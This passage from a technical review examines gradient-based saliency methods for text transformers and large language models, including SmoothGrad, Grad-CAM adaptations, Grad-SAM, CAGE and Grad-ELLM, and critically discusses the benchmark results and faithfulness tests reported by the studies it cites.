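| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

On the fine-tuned model the norm clearly led, which agrees with the planted-shortcut results. On the general model the lead nearly disappeared, and on full reviews gradient × input was slightly better. On a third dataset, a set of news articles to be sorted by topic, the general model's maps did no better than random rankings. The refilled texts read naturally, which avoids the usual objection to removal tests. However, the words added by the gap-filling model may themselves change the answer, and with a cap of 50% all the scores are close together.

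Both versions of Gemma predict the next token, which here is a class label, so next-word prediction does not by itself rule out the norm. The norm seems to work best when a model has specialised in one classification task, though only Gemma allows a direct comparison.

### Little left for SmoothGrad to improve

Bastings and colleagues tested neither SmoothGrad nor Grad-CAM, but their results limit how much SmoothGrad could improve on the plain gradient. With the L2 norm on BERT, the plain gradient already finds nearly all the planted tokens, so averaging over noisy copies could raise precision by at most 0.01 on seven of the nine datasets. The largest possible gain is 0.13, for the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews.

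With gradient × input on BERT, scores start between 0.29 and 0.59, so SmoothGrad would have a lot of room to improve them. This combination, a dot product on a transformer, is also the one that gained from smoothing in Ding and Koehn's benchmark. A study could report a large improvement from adding SmoothGrad to gradient × input and still score below the unsmoothed norm. To show that smoothing helps on text classifiers, an experiment would have to compare the smoothed maps with the best unsmoothed word score for that model.

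A plain gradient that finds planted tokens is not perfect on ordinary text. On the classifiers of Zafar and colleagues, gradient length was far from perfect, and SmoothGrad barely improved on it.

The effect of averaging is harder to predict for the LSTM. The norm misses one token of each two-token shortcut. Averaging would help if that token's gradient fluctuates around a useful value, but it would do little if the LSTM's output has levelled off with respect to the token.

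### Planted shortcuts since 2025

Sarpong and Commey still recommend the protocol because, unlike human annotators' highlights, it establishes what a model relies on. Later studies have made the shortcuts more realistic or used them for other purposes.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) objected that earlier planted shortcuts were extreme cases. They planted actors' names in film reviews, linking one name to positive reviews and another to negative ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 25,000 reviews, of which only 0.3% contained a planted name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% when they swapped in the actor linked to negative reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review whose planted name was linked to the opposite sentiment.

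At a frequency of 0.3%, the model still used the rest of the review, so the planted name need not be the most important word and precision at k would be an unfair measure. Eshuijs and colleagues instead measured how well each method's scores separated the planted name from a random name in the same review. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients at every frequency they tried. So did their own method, which finds the attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) that push the model towards a label and traces their effect back to the tokens. Their method had some advantage, since they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names. They did not test the plain gradient with any word score, so it is unknown whether the norm would still work well on a subtler shortcut.

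*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) used planted tokens to track how a shortcut develops during training. It put a token that matched the label at the start of 80% of the training texts for DistilBERT and MiniLM, two small transformers, and measured the token's share of the total saliency after each pass through the data. The share peaked around the third of five passes, while accuracy on clean texts stayed high. The only saliency score it used was the absolute value of gradient × input. Taking the absolute value should keep a planted token from ranking last because of its sign, but the dot product of gradient and input did badly on BERT, a close relative of both models, so the token's share of the saliency may understate how much the models used it.

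*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to score a language model's internal features instead of its input words. The texts came in pairs that differed only in a known sentiment signal. Attribution picked out the affected features with a score of 0.79 when the signal had been inserted and 0.52 when it had been deleted, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Planting a token tests only whether a map can find something that is present. If a classifier calls a review negative because it contains no praise, the text has no word for a map to highlight as the reason.

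## Grad-CAM inside a text transformer

The planted-shortcut experiments scored each word at the embedding layer, before the model had processed it. On images, much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from scoring a deep layer instead. Grad-CAM has to be modified to bring that advantage to text, because attention prevents the original calculation from working on a deep transformer layer with text positions in place of grid cells. The modified versions differ enough from the original that "Grad-CAM" on text can mean several different calculations.

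### How far a position drifts from its word

An attention head in BERT computes the new vector for position i as a weighted sum over every position in the text, zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from position j and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The weights are never exactly zero, so after one layer the vector at each position depends at least slightly on every word. A cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, by contrast, depends on only a limited patch of the image.

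Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in a pretrained 12-layer BERT, using 408 short texts with an average of 58 tokens. For each vector inside the model, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token, took its L2 norm and divided by the total. This gives each input token a share of the vector:

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
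|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An even split across 58 tokens would give each about 1.7% of the influence, so a word still stands out at its own position in the last layer. Most of the remaining influence comes from nearby words, although distant words gain influence with depth. A deep position therefore represents a neighbourhood more than a single word. These shares are rough because they are themselves gradient scores, which only describe the effect of small changes.

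The same study also found that a linear map could identify the original token of a last-layer vector 93% of the time, choosing among the tokens of the same text. The two results are compatible because a vector can keep enough information to identify its original token while taking most of its content from elsewhere. This can make a saliency map misleading. If the vector at "movie" in "a dreadful movie" has absorbed "dreadful", a high score at that position will highlight "movie", although the evidence came from the word before it.

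### Why the last layer gives a blank map

BERT puts a special classification token at the start of every text, and the usual classifier reads only that token's vector in the last layer. Call the last-layer vectors h₁ to hₙ, with the classification token first. The class score is S = w·h₁ + b, where w and b are the classifier's learned weights, so:

∂S/∂hᵢ = w for i = 1, and 0 for every other i

The words have already influenced the classification token in earlier layers, but changing their vectors at this stage doesn't affect the score. Multiplying gradient by activation at each position therefore gives zero for every word.

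Grad-CAM's averaging step hides the problem but doesn't solve it. The average gradient over all n positions is w/n, so the word at position i gets a score of (w·hᵢ)/n, or zero if that is negative. Apart from the factor of 1/n and the constant b, this is the score the classifier would give if it read position i instead of position 1. But the classifier reads only position 1, and nothing in its training makes w meaningful at other positions. If the average leaves out the classification token, every weight is zero and the map is blank.

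Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, saw this on ViT-B/16, an image transformer that also classifies from one special token. When they averaged the gradient over the image patches for a photograph of a terrier, the final-layer maps were nearly blank. Middle layers often located the object more plausibly, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues got better maps from deeper layers on VGG-16.

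Taking gradients at the input to the last layer, instead of its output, makes them nonzero for the words. Without normalisation and the feed-forward step, and with the attention weights treated as fixed, the last layer of a one-head transformer computes h₁ + Σⱼ a₁ⱼVhⱼ for the classification token, where V is a learned matrix. The gradient at the word in position j is then a₁ⱼVᵀw, so words get gradients in proportion to the attention they receive from the classification token. Software guides have adopted this fix for image models. MMPretrain's *cam visualization* explains the zero gradients and, in its example for a standard image transformer, takes the activations from the normalisation step at the start of the last block.

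Another solution is to change the classifier. *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection* (2022) averages BERT's last-layer vectors over all positions and applies a linear layer. Every position then has the same gradient, w/n, and class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, applies as it does on images. The word at position i gets the score w·hᵢ, which is now part of the class score. This removes the zeros, but each vector still mixes in information from other words, so the score at "movie" may still come from "dreadful". It also requires training a new classifier, which Grad-CAM was meant to avoid.

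### Scoring a middle layer and decoding it

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, tried to solve both problems in an already trained model. They score a middle layer, where the gradients are not zero, and then use part of the model to map the scores back to words. They chose later layers because earlier research on BERT had found mostly word order in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and task-specific information near the top. A map made at layer 7 uses only the gradient of the computation above that layer.

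The method relies on the word-prediction head, the component that BERT and RoBERTa use during pretraining to guess masked words. It turns a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The map takes four steps:

1. Run the text through the classifier and record the vector at each position of the chosen layer.
2. At each position, multiply each entry of the vector by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that entry, and add up the products.
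3. Pass each vector through the word-prediction head, and keep only the probabilities of tokens that occur in the text.
4. Score each token by adding up the position totals from step 2, each multiplied by the probability of the token at that position. Replace negative results with zero.

Hou and Castanon illustrate the idea with the two-word input "big dog". The following numbers are invented, with vectors of two entries:

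| | First position ("big") | Second position ("dog") |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the chosen layer | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Total of gradient × activation | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Probability of "big" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If each score were assigned to the word at its own position, the map would mark only "big", with 4 against 0 for "dog". After decoding, "big" gets 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0 and "dog" gets 0.6 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.7. "Dog" ranks first because, judging by the head's output, the first position mostly holds information about "dog". The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from its formula: it discards negative terms before adding, which would give 1.2 and 2.4, and it uses only the highest probabilities.

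Hou and Castanon call this Grad-CAM, but step 2 omits the averaging that defines the image method. Image Grad-CAM would average the gradients over the two positions, giving weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and position scores of 3.5 and 3.0 instead of 4 and −1. Step 2 multiplies each position by its own gradient, which Draelos and Carin call HiResCAM. At layer 0, where no decoding is needed, the formula becomes gradient × input with the negative scores removed. This is nearly the same score that did badly on BERT in the planted-shortcut experiments.

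The decoding step relies on the conjecture that a head trained on last-layer vectors also works on middle-layer ones. Hou and Castanon argue that each layer's output is roughly a weighted combination of its inputs, so all layers share one space. Earlier results from Brunner and colleagues give this some support. Their linear map trained on layer 12 recovered tokens about as well or better at earlier layers, though the one trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of them at layers 11 and 12. However, they trained these maps specifically to recover tokens, whereas the head was trained to fill in masked words.

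A more basic objection is that the head's probabilities describe which word fits at a position, not which words influenced the vector there. In "not good", the word "not" may completely change the vector at "good", yet the head may still predict "good" with near certainty. The decoded map would then give "not" a low score despite its effect. Repeated tokens also share a single score, so the map can't distinguish a "not" that matters from one that doesn't.

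Decoding doesn't solve the problem at the last layer either. If the classifier reads only the first position, only that position has a nonzero total, and every token's score is this total multiplied by the head's probability at the first position. The words would then rank in the same order for every class with a positive total.

### Results on sentiment and news topics

Hou and Castanon tested the method on RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers, using two classification tasks. The first, SST-2, consists of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, of which they used the 872 in the validation set. The second, AG News, has 7,600 test items from news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

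In the hiding test, they masked tokens and removed them from attention, and tracked the model's accuracy as more of the text disappeared. The main text describes hiding the least important tokens first, but the appendix and the results fit the opposite order. The hiding and revealing tests are text versions of the deletion and insertion curves used on images, and each score is the area under the accuracy curve. On SST-2 the results were:

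| Map | Revealing (higher is better) | Hiding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Plain gradient | 0.799 | 0.756 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.795 | 0.762 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 |
| Grad-CAM, layer 0 | 0.797 | 0.713 |
| Decoded, layer 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 |
| Decoded, layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 |
| Decoded, layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 |
| Decoded, layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 |

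Layer 7 did best on both tests, and the layers around it were also clearly better than layer 0. On AG News, the method had stronger competitors:

| Map | Revealing | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Grad-CAM, layer 0 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded, layer 6 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Decoded, layer 8 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Decoded, layer 9 | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| LIME | 0.851 | 0.792 |
| Occlusion | 0.894 | 0.731 |
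| Integrated Gradients | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.905 | 0.567 |

Shapley sampling adds the tokens to a baseline in random order and records how much each one changes the output, averaged here over 25 orders. It scored best on both tests, narrowly on revealing and by a wide margin on hiding. It has an advantage because it builds its maps from the same kind of change that the tests use. It also needs far more computation. For an article of 40 tokens, 25 orders take about 1,000 runs of the model, while a decoded map takes one forward and one backward pass.

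Hou and Castanon also looked for words that a method scores as important to more than one class. They summed each token's scores over all the texts predicted to belong to a class, gave extra weight to words that are rare in Wikipedia, and compared the top 50 lists. On SST-2, the lists for positive and negative reviews shared no tokens when the scores came from decoded layer 7, three when they came from the plain gradient, and six when they came from SmoothGrad, including "dreadful" and "painfully". They interpret the overlap as a sign of noise, but a score without a sign will correctly mark "dreadful" in a positive review, because the word affects the output by counting against the prediction. The decoded map drops such words when it removes negative values, so the test favours that method.

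### Weak points in the comparison

Hou and Castanon chose the best maps from 12 candidates, one per layer, using the same sentences on which they report the scores. The best layers were 5 to 8 on SST-2 and 6, 8 and 9 on AG News. Four neighbouring layers all did well on SST-2, so the gain there isn't due to one lucky layer. Picking the right layer for a new task is harder. They also applied the decoding to the plain gradient instead of Grad-CAM. On AG News this helped at layer 6, where revealing rose from 0.883 to 0.891 and hiding fell from 0.765 to 0.716. At layer 7, the best layer for Grad-CAM on SST-2, it made both scores worse (0.847 and 0.774).

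In that experiment, the undecoded plain gradient on AG News scored 0.883 and 0.765, beating decoded Grad-CAM at layers 8 and 9 on both tests. Of the three "best" layers, only layer 6 did better than the plain gradient, so choosing either of the other two would have given no improvement over the simplest map.

On SST-2, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were applied to RoBERTa-large, whereas the decoded maps were applied to the smaller RoBERTa-base. If the larger model predicts better when words are missing, both of its curves will be higher, which helps it on revealing and hurts it on hiding. Layer 7's lead on revealing is therefore probably real, but its lead on hiding may be inflated. The cleanest comparison is between layers 0 and 7 of RoBERTa-base, where revealing improved from 0.797 to 0.867 and hiding from 0.713 to 0.609. These gains are substantial, though layer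 0 is a weak starting point.

The published comparisons include an undecoded map only at layer 0. Without one from a middle layer, they can't separate the effect of decoding from the effect of the layer. If the head nearly always predicts the word that belongs at a position, decoding barely changes the scores, and the improvement comes from the layer alone. That would resemble the result on images, where Rao and colleagues found that simpler methods matched Grad-CAM once they used the same deep layer. If the undecoded map from a middle layer did badly, that would be evidence that the head undoes some of the mixing.

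Wall and colleagues estimate that a single standard image transformer allows well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM variants, depending on the layer, the activations used within it and how the gradients are turned into weights. A text transformer offers most of the same choices, plus the choice of decoding. With so many variants available, a good-looking heat map is weak evidence unless the researcher chose the variant on separate data.

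### SmoothGrad on the same sentences

SmoothGrad gained nothing on SST-2. Its revealing score was 0.795, compared with 0.799 for the plain gradient, and its hiding score was 0.762 against 0.756. Averaged over the curve, a difference of 0.004 amounts to three or four sentences out of 872, so the two are practically tied. In next-word prediction, by contrast, averaging over noisy copies had greatly improved the maps of transformers. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

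| | Sentiment on SST-2 | Agreement in number and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Model | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned as a classifier | 16-layer language model with a small probe on top |
| Quantity differentiated | loss for the model's own prediction | score of the predicted number or gender |
| Word score | norm of the gradient, by the toolkit's description | gradient × input |
| Noise | "small", with no stated level | 30 copies, with a level checked on held-out data |
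| Test | accuracy as words disappear or return | whether the right noun outranks the wrong ones |

The SST-2 settings come from *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a software toolkit that reduces each token's gradient to its L2 norm. Hou and Castanon mention an L1 norm instead, so the exact score is uncertain. If they used either norm, the tie is less surprising, because Ding and Koehn had found the norm much worse in a preliminary study, and their gains from smoothing came with gradient × input. Hou and Castanon's layer-0 map is close to that product, but they did not try smoothing it.

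The noise level is the other likely cause. If the toolkit's "small" noise was too small, it would have left the maps almost unchanged. But the noise level can't be the full explanation, because Zafar and colleagues tuned it on similar classifiers and still gained only one point with norm scores. Ding and colleagues blamed the failure of the unsmoothed map in the transformer translator on strong non-linearity almost everywhere. A fine-tuned classifier of short sentences may be smoother near its inputs, but nobody has compared the two kinds of model directly.

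Differentiating the loss may also weaken the averaging over noisy copies. With two classes, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the predicted class, and its gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the gap between the two class scores. The factor 1 − p is the same for every word in a single input, so it doesn't affect how the words rank, but it varies between noisy copies. A copy that the model classifies with p = 0.97 counts 100 times as much as one with p = 0.9997, a confidence that RoBERTa reached on some of the example sentences. A few uncertain copies could then determine most of the average. This effect follows from the formula, but it is unknown whether it was large enough to matter on SST-2.

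The SST-2 result is evidence against one toolkit's version of SmoothGrad on sentiment classifiers, which is the version many users would have tried. Running the test on one model using gradient × input, with and without noise, would separate the effect of the word-scoring method from the effect of the task.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Grad-SAM takes the other obvious route and applies the Grad-CAM idea to attention weights instead of position vectors. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, compute the gradient G of the class score with respect to every attention weight A in BERT. They set negative gradients to zero, multiply by the weights, and add up everything that concerns the attention token i receives:

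rᵢ = (1/LMN) × Σ A × ReLU(G), summed over all L layers, all M heads and all N tokens that attend to i

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each word's score combines 144 attention maps. A word scores high if other tokens attend to it and more attention to it would raise the class score.

Grad-CAM removes negative values after adding up its feature maps, while Grad-SAM removes negative gradients before adding. Barkan and colleagues explain that most attention weights are close to zero and many of them have negative gradients, which can together outweigh the few weights that matter. Suppose a word receives one attention weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 1, and 20 weights of 0.02 with gradients of −3. The full sum is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, but removing the negative gradients first leaves 0.8. The score is then no longer an estimate of the word's total effect, because those 20 small weights may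 actually lower the class score.

Barkan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four tasks, masked the top fifth of the tokens according to each method, and recorded the fall in accuracy, in points:

| Ranking | Review sentences | AG News | Full reviews | MultiRC (reading comprehension) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 16.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Attention of the classification token | 16.5 | 17.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
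| Attention in all layers | 11.3 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Attention × all gradients | 15.2 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| Positive gradients only | 17.9 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| Grad-SAM | 19.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 | 12.2 |

Grad-SAM was best on three tasks. On AG News, the classification token's attention did clearly better, contrary to the paper's statement that Grad-SAM outperformed the other methods. Removing the negative gradients contributed more than the attention weights did, since positive gradients alone came within two points of Grad-SAM on every task. The methods in the first two rows come from an earlier study and, according to Barkan and colleagues, involve training an additional model, so those comparisons are not quite like for like.

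The opposite test kept only the top fifth of the tokens and masked the rest. On AG News, BERT then reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.921 with Grad-SAM and 0.911 with the classification token's attention, compared with 0.942 on the full text. For tasks with several classes, however, Grad-SAM explains the correct class, even if BERT predicted another one. Keeping only the words that support the correct answer can fix some of BERT's mistakes and raise the score even if the map is no more faithful. In two-class tasks, the model has a single score that rises for one class and falls for the other, so the formula as written keeps only evidence for the first class, even in texts that BERT assigns to the second.

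Multiplying by attention also makes the scores depend on weights that the model's output may not uniquely determine. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT-base), different sets of attention weights can produce the same output. In the simplest case, two positions have identical vectors vⱼ in some head. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9, and both weights have the same gradient, but Grad-SAM would give the position with the larger weight nine times the other's score in that head.

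Grad-SAM does not account for the mixing of information between tokens. By layer 10, the vector at position 3 contains information from much of the surrounding text, but Grad-SAM credits all attention to that vector to the third word. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) tracks this mixing. Its method weights each layer's attention by gradients and by relevance scores passed back from the output, keeps the positive part, and adds the identity matrix to account for residual connections. It then multiplies the matrices from all layers and takes the row for the classification token.

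Suppose a two-layer model has attention weights of 0.5 from the classification token to position 3 in the upper layer and 0.4 from position 3 to position 2 in the lower layer. Multiplying the layers gives the word at position 2 a score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through this indirect route, whereas Grad-SAM assigns the upper layer's whole 0.5 to the word at position 3. The multiplication needs no word-prediction head and follows the routes by which information reached the classification token. Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over earlier methods, but their text benchmark tests whether a map finds the passages that people marked as the reason for a decision, which measures plausibility.

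## Gradient maps for large language models that generate text

The transformers in the sentiment and news-topic experiments made one decision per text, so one saliency map could explain that decision. A model such as Llama or Mistral writes its answer one token at a time and chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. If it writes 100 tokens in reply to a 50-token prompt, it makes 100 decisions, and each has its own map. The maps also get longer, from 50 tokens for the first to 149 for the last, because the model takes its earlier output as input along with the prompt.

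### Choosing what to explain

When a model answers "Positive" or "Negative", the score of the label word can serve as the class score. Free text has no equally obvious target because many next words may be acceptable, and a map for one of them may explain little about why the model gave that answer.

One option is to explain the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 926 mistakes that Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters made on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the earliest wrong token and a replacement that led to a correct answer, but found such a pair for only about 200. They computed the maps with AttnLRP. In one case, the smallest model wrote a comma despite an instruction to avoid commas. The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma in that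 model's map, but it clearly did in the largest model's map.

The researchers could find a cause of the mistake in the map of the input for most of the instruction-following, coding and agent tasks, but many mistakes in mathematics stayed unexplained. They made these judgements by eye, though masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was, on average, enough to turn the model away from its error.

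Gradient maps can also explain quantities that don't require choosing a target token. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) differentiate either the length of the model's final vector, which governs how confident the prediction is, or the vector's component in the direction that would most change the whole distribution over next words.

### Chaining maps across generated tokens

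People usually want to know which parts of the prompt led to an answer. The common approach adds up the maps of the answer's tokens and discards the scores assigned to earlier output. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that this loses any influence the prompt had through intermediate steps.

Suppose a model reads a prompt of two sentences, writes an intermediate result and then gives a final answer. The intermediate result gets 0.8 of its influence from sentence 1 and 0.2 from sentence 2. The final answer gets 0.8 from the intermediate result, 0.05 directly from sentence 1 and 0.15 directly from sentence 2. A map of direct influence on the answer ranks sentence 2 well above sentence 1. Including the influence that passes through the intermediate result reverses the order, with a total of 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.69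 for sentence 1 and 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.31 for sentence 2.

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, does this for every path at once. It sets negative scores to zero, scales each map to sum to 1, and stacks the maps as the rows of a matrix W. The total influence is then W(I − W)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. CAGE works with any kind of map.

The two steps that make the sums well behaved also discard information. One removes from the chain any word that lowered a token's score. The other makes every token's map sum to 1, so a token that the model would have written after almost any prompt passes on as much influence as one that depended heavily on a particular sentence. Still, Walker and Ewetz found that dropping either step made the maps substantially less faithful.

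They tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scoring whole sentences. In the MorehopQA dataset, the model must combine several facts from a long text and reason about them. In Facts, it must repeat some of the statements in its prompt. The test replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, highest-ranked first, and recorded the area under the curve of the original output's probability. A lower area is better. These are the results for two of the five kinds of map, with direct influence first and chained influence second:

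| Map | MorehopQA, Llama 3 8B | MorehopQA, Qwen 3 8B | Facts, Llama 3 8B | Facts, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.474 → 0.412 | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.299 → 0.290 | 0.210 → 0.202 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time | 0.341 → 0.307 | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.245 → 0.227 | 0.207 → 0.159 |

Chaining improved all 40 scores on these datasets, by 11% on average, and all 40 on a set of mathematics problems, by 16% on average. But on MorehopQA the kind of map mattered more than chaining, and chained Integrated Gradients still did worse than unchained sentence replacement. The test favours sentence replacement, as deletion tests on images favour RISE.

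Walker and Ewetz also inserted irrelevant sentences into the mathematics problems and checked whether the map spread its scores roughly evenly over the original sentences. Chaining improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons. With Integrated Gradients, chaining raised it from 0.551 to 0.635 on the smallest Llama but lowered it from 0.160 to 0.151 on the 8-billion-parameter one. The study did not include Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, though CAGE could chain either.

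### Grad-CAM for the next token

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) adapts Grad-CAM to models that generate text. Its method, Grad-ELLM, builds on a version for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Grad-ELLM explains the score l of the next token from the attention output at the last position, where the model predicts that token.

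In each layer, this output is a vector o, a sum of the vectors vᵢ that attention collects from every position i, weighted by λᵢ. Grad-ELLM computes the gradient of l with respect to each entry c of o, and uses it as the weight of that entry:

Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c w_c × λᵢ × vᵢ_c), where w_c = ∂l/∂o_c

Suppose the vectors have two entries and the gradient is (2, −1). The word "dull" has the vector (3, 1) and an attention weight of 0.5, so its score is 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 2.5. The word "the" has the vector (1, 3) and a weight of 0.3, so its score is 0.3 × (2 − 3) = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The method then combines the scores from a chosen number of layers.

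Like Grad-CAM, Grad-ELLM uses gradients as weights for a layer's features and discards negative totals. Image Grad-CAM averages each gradient over all positions, whereas Grad-ELLM uses only the gradient at the last position. This avoids the zero gradients that make word scores zero at the last layer. When Grad-ELLM uses the model's own attention weights, its formula for a single layer amounts to gradient × activation with the attention held fixed. It therefore resembles Grad-CAM mostly because it works on deep features.

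Huang and Chan, however, replace the model's attention weights with the similarities from which the model computes them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For three words with similarities of 4, 3 and 0, the usual softmax gives weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while rescaling gives 1, 0.75 and 0. They argue that this reveals words to which the model gave little weight but which carry similar information to the ones it attended to. The resulting map therefore partly reflects words the model could have used, rather than only those it did use.

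Like Grad-SAM, the method ignores the mixing of information between positions in earlier layers.

### Fixing how much text remains

Huang and Chan's metric corrects a fault in two measures that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. Those measures avoid a strict cut-off between important and unimportant words. One keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. The other removes each word with that probability. Both measure how far the model's next-token distribution moves, relative to how far it moves when every embedding is zero.

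A map with high scores therefore keeps more words. On film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 words on average and Grad-ELLM kept 62. Attention, the plain gradient and three related gradient methods kept 17 to 21. In the original keeping test, random scores got 0.132, better than every method except Grad-ELLM (0.138), while the plain gradient got 0.087. The test therefore measures the amount of text kept more than the quality of the map.

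The correction raises every score in a map to the same power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, four words with scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 average 0.22. With α = ½ the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.4. The words' ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps, or removes, the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. But a score of zero stays zero under any power, so a map with many zeros cannot reach a high average.

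The metric still sets embeddings to zero, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text. They also describe a version that freezes the attention weights at their original values, so removing a word changes the content it supplies but not where the model attends.

### What Grad-ELLM gained

They tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, on five datasets: film reviews, single review sentences, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about characters' motives in stories, and the continuation of short biographies. For the two kinds of free text, they scored every fifth generated token and averaged the results. These are the averages over all five datasets, where higher is better:

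| Map | Removing, Llama | Removing, Mistral | Keeping, Llama | Keeping, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.365 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Plain gradient | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.467 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.460 |
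| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.454 |

Grad-ELLM ranked first on both models in the test that removes important words. No method dominated the test that keeps them, and Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine on both models, ahead of only random scores and a method that uses a second language model to replace words.

Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama comes almost entirely from BoolQ, where it scored 2.398, against 2.221 for the plain gradient and 1.888 for a random map. No method exceeded 0.82 on any other dataset. A score above 1 means that removing some of the words moved the prediction further than blanking the whole input. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on Llama falls to 0.550, against 0.543 for the plain gradient and 0.502 for the random map. Attention and Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time, then lead with 0.567 and 0.568. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT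 by 0.003, and the random map scores best on review sentences.

Grad-ELLM also had an advantage in tuning. Huang and Chan tried combining 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers and kept the number that did best for each dataset and model, but they ran most of the other methods with default settings. Hou and Castanon chose their layers in much the same way.

Grad-ELLM did less well in other versions of the test. With frozen attention, it still came first at removing words on Mistral (0.664, against 0.644 for the plain gradient) but fell behind the plain gradient on Llama (0.500 against 0.516). Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three classification datasets, measuring how often the predicted label flipped. Grad-ELLM did fairly well at deletion but worse than all the gradient methods at insertion. On Llama, using the model's real attention weights instead of the rescaled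 ones improved both scores. Huang and Chan explain that a dense map has many words with similar scores, so a little noise can swap their order.

Speed is a clearer gain. A map for one film review took 0.32 seconds on Llama, compared with 0.63 for the plain gradient, 6.45 for Integrated Gradients with 16 steps and 45.2 for Value Zeroing.

Most methods beat random scores only when π, the share of words kept in the keeping test or removed in the removing test, was above about a half. For review sentences on Llama, most methods beat random scores in the keeping test when 50% to 65% of the words remained. In the removing test, some methods did so only after at least 60% of the words were gone. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the model needs that much context to do the task at all or whether the maps rank the top words badly.

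The plain gradient gave weak results in the study. SmoothGrad was not tested, so the study leaves open whether averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input would improve them.

### How the test replaces words

*ICE* shows that how the removed tokens are replaced can change how a map is judged. Its test keeps the fifth of the tokens that score highest on the map and either deletes the rest or replaces them with words from other texts in the same dataset, excluding words that give away a label. It then compares the result with 50 random choices of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random choices that the map beats, so 50% is chance.

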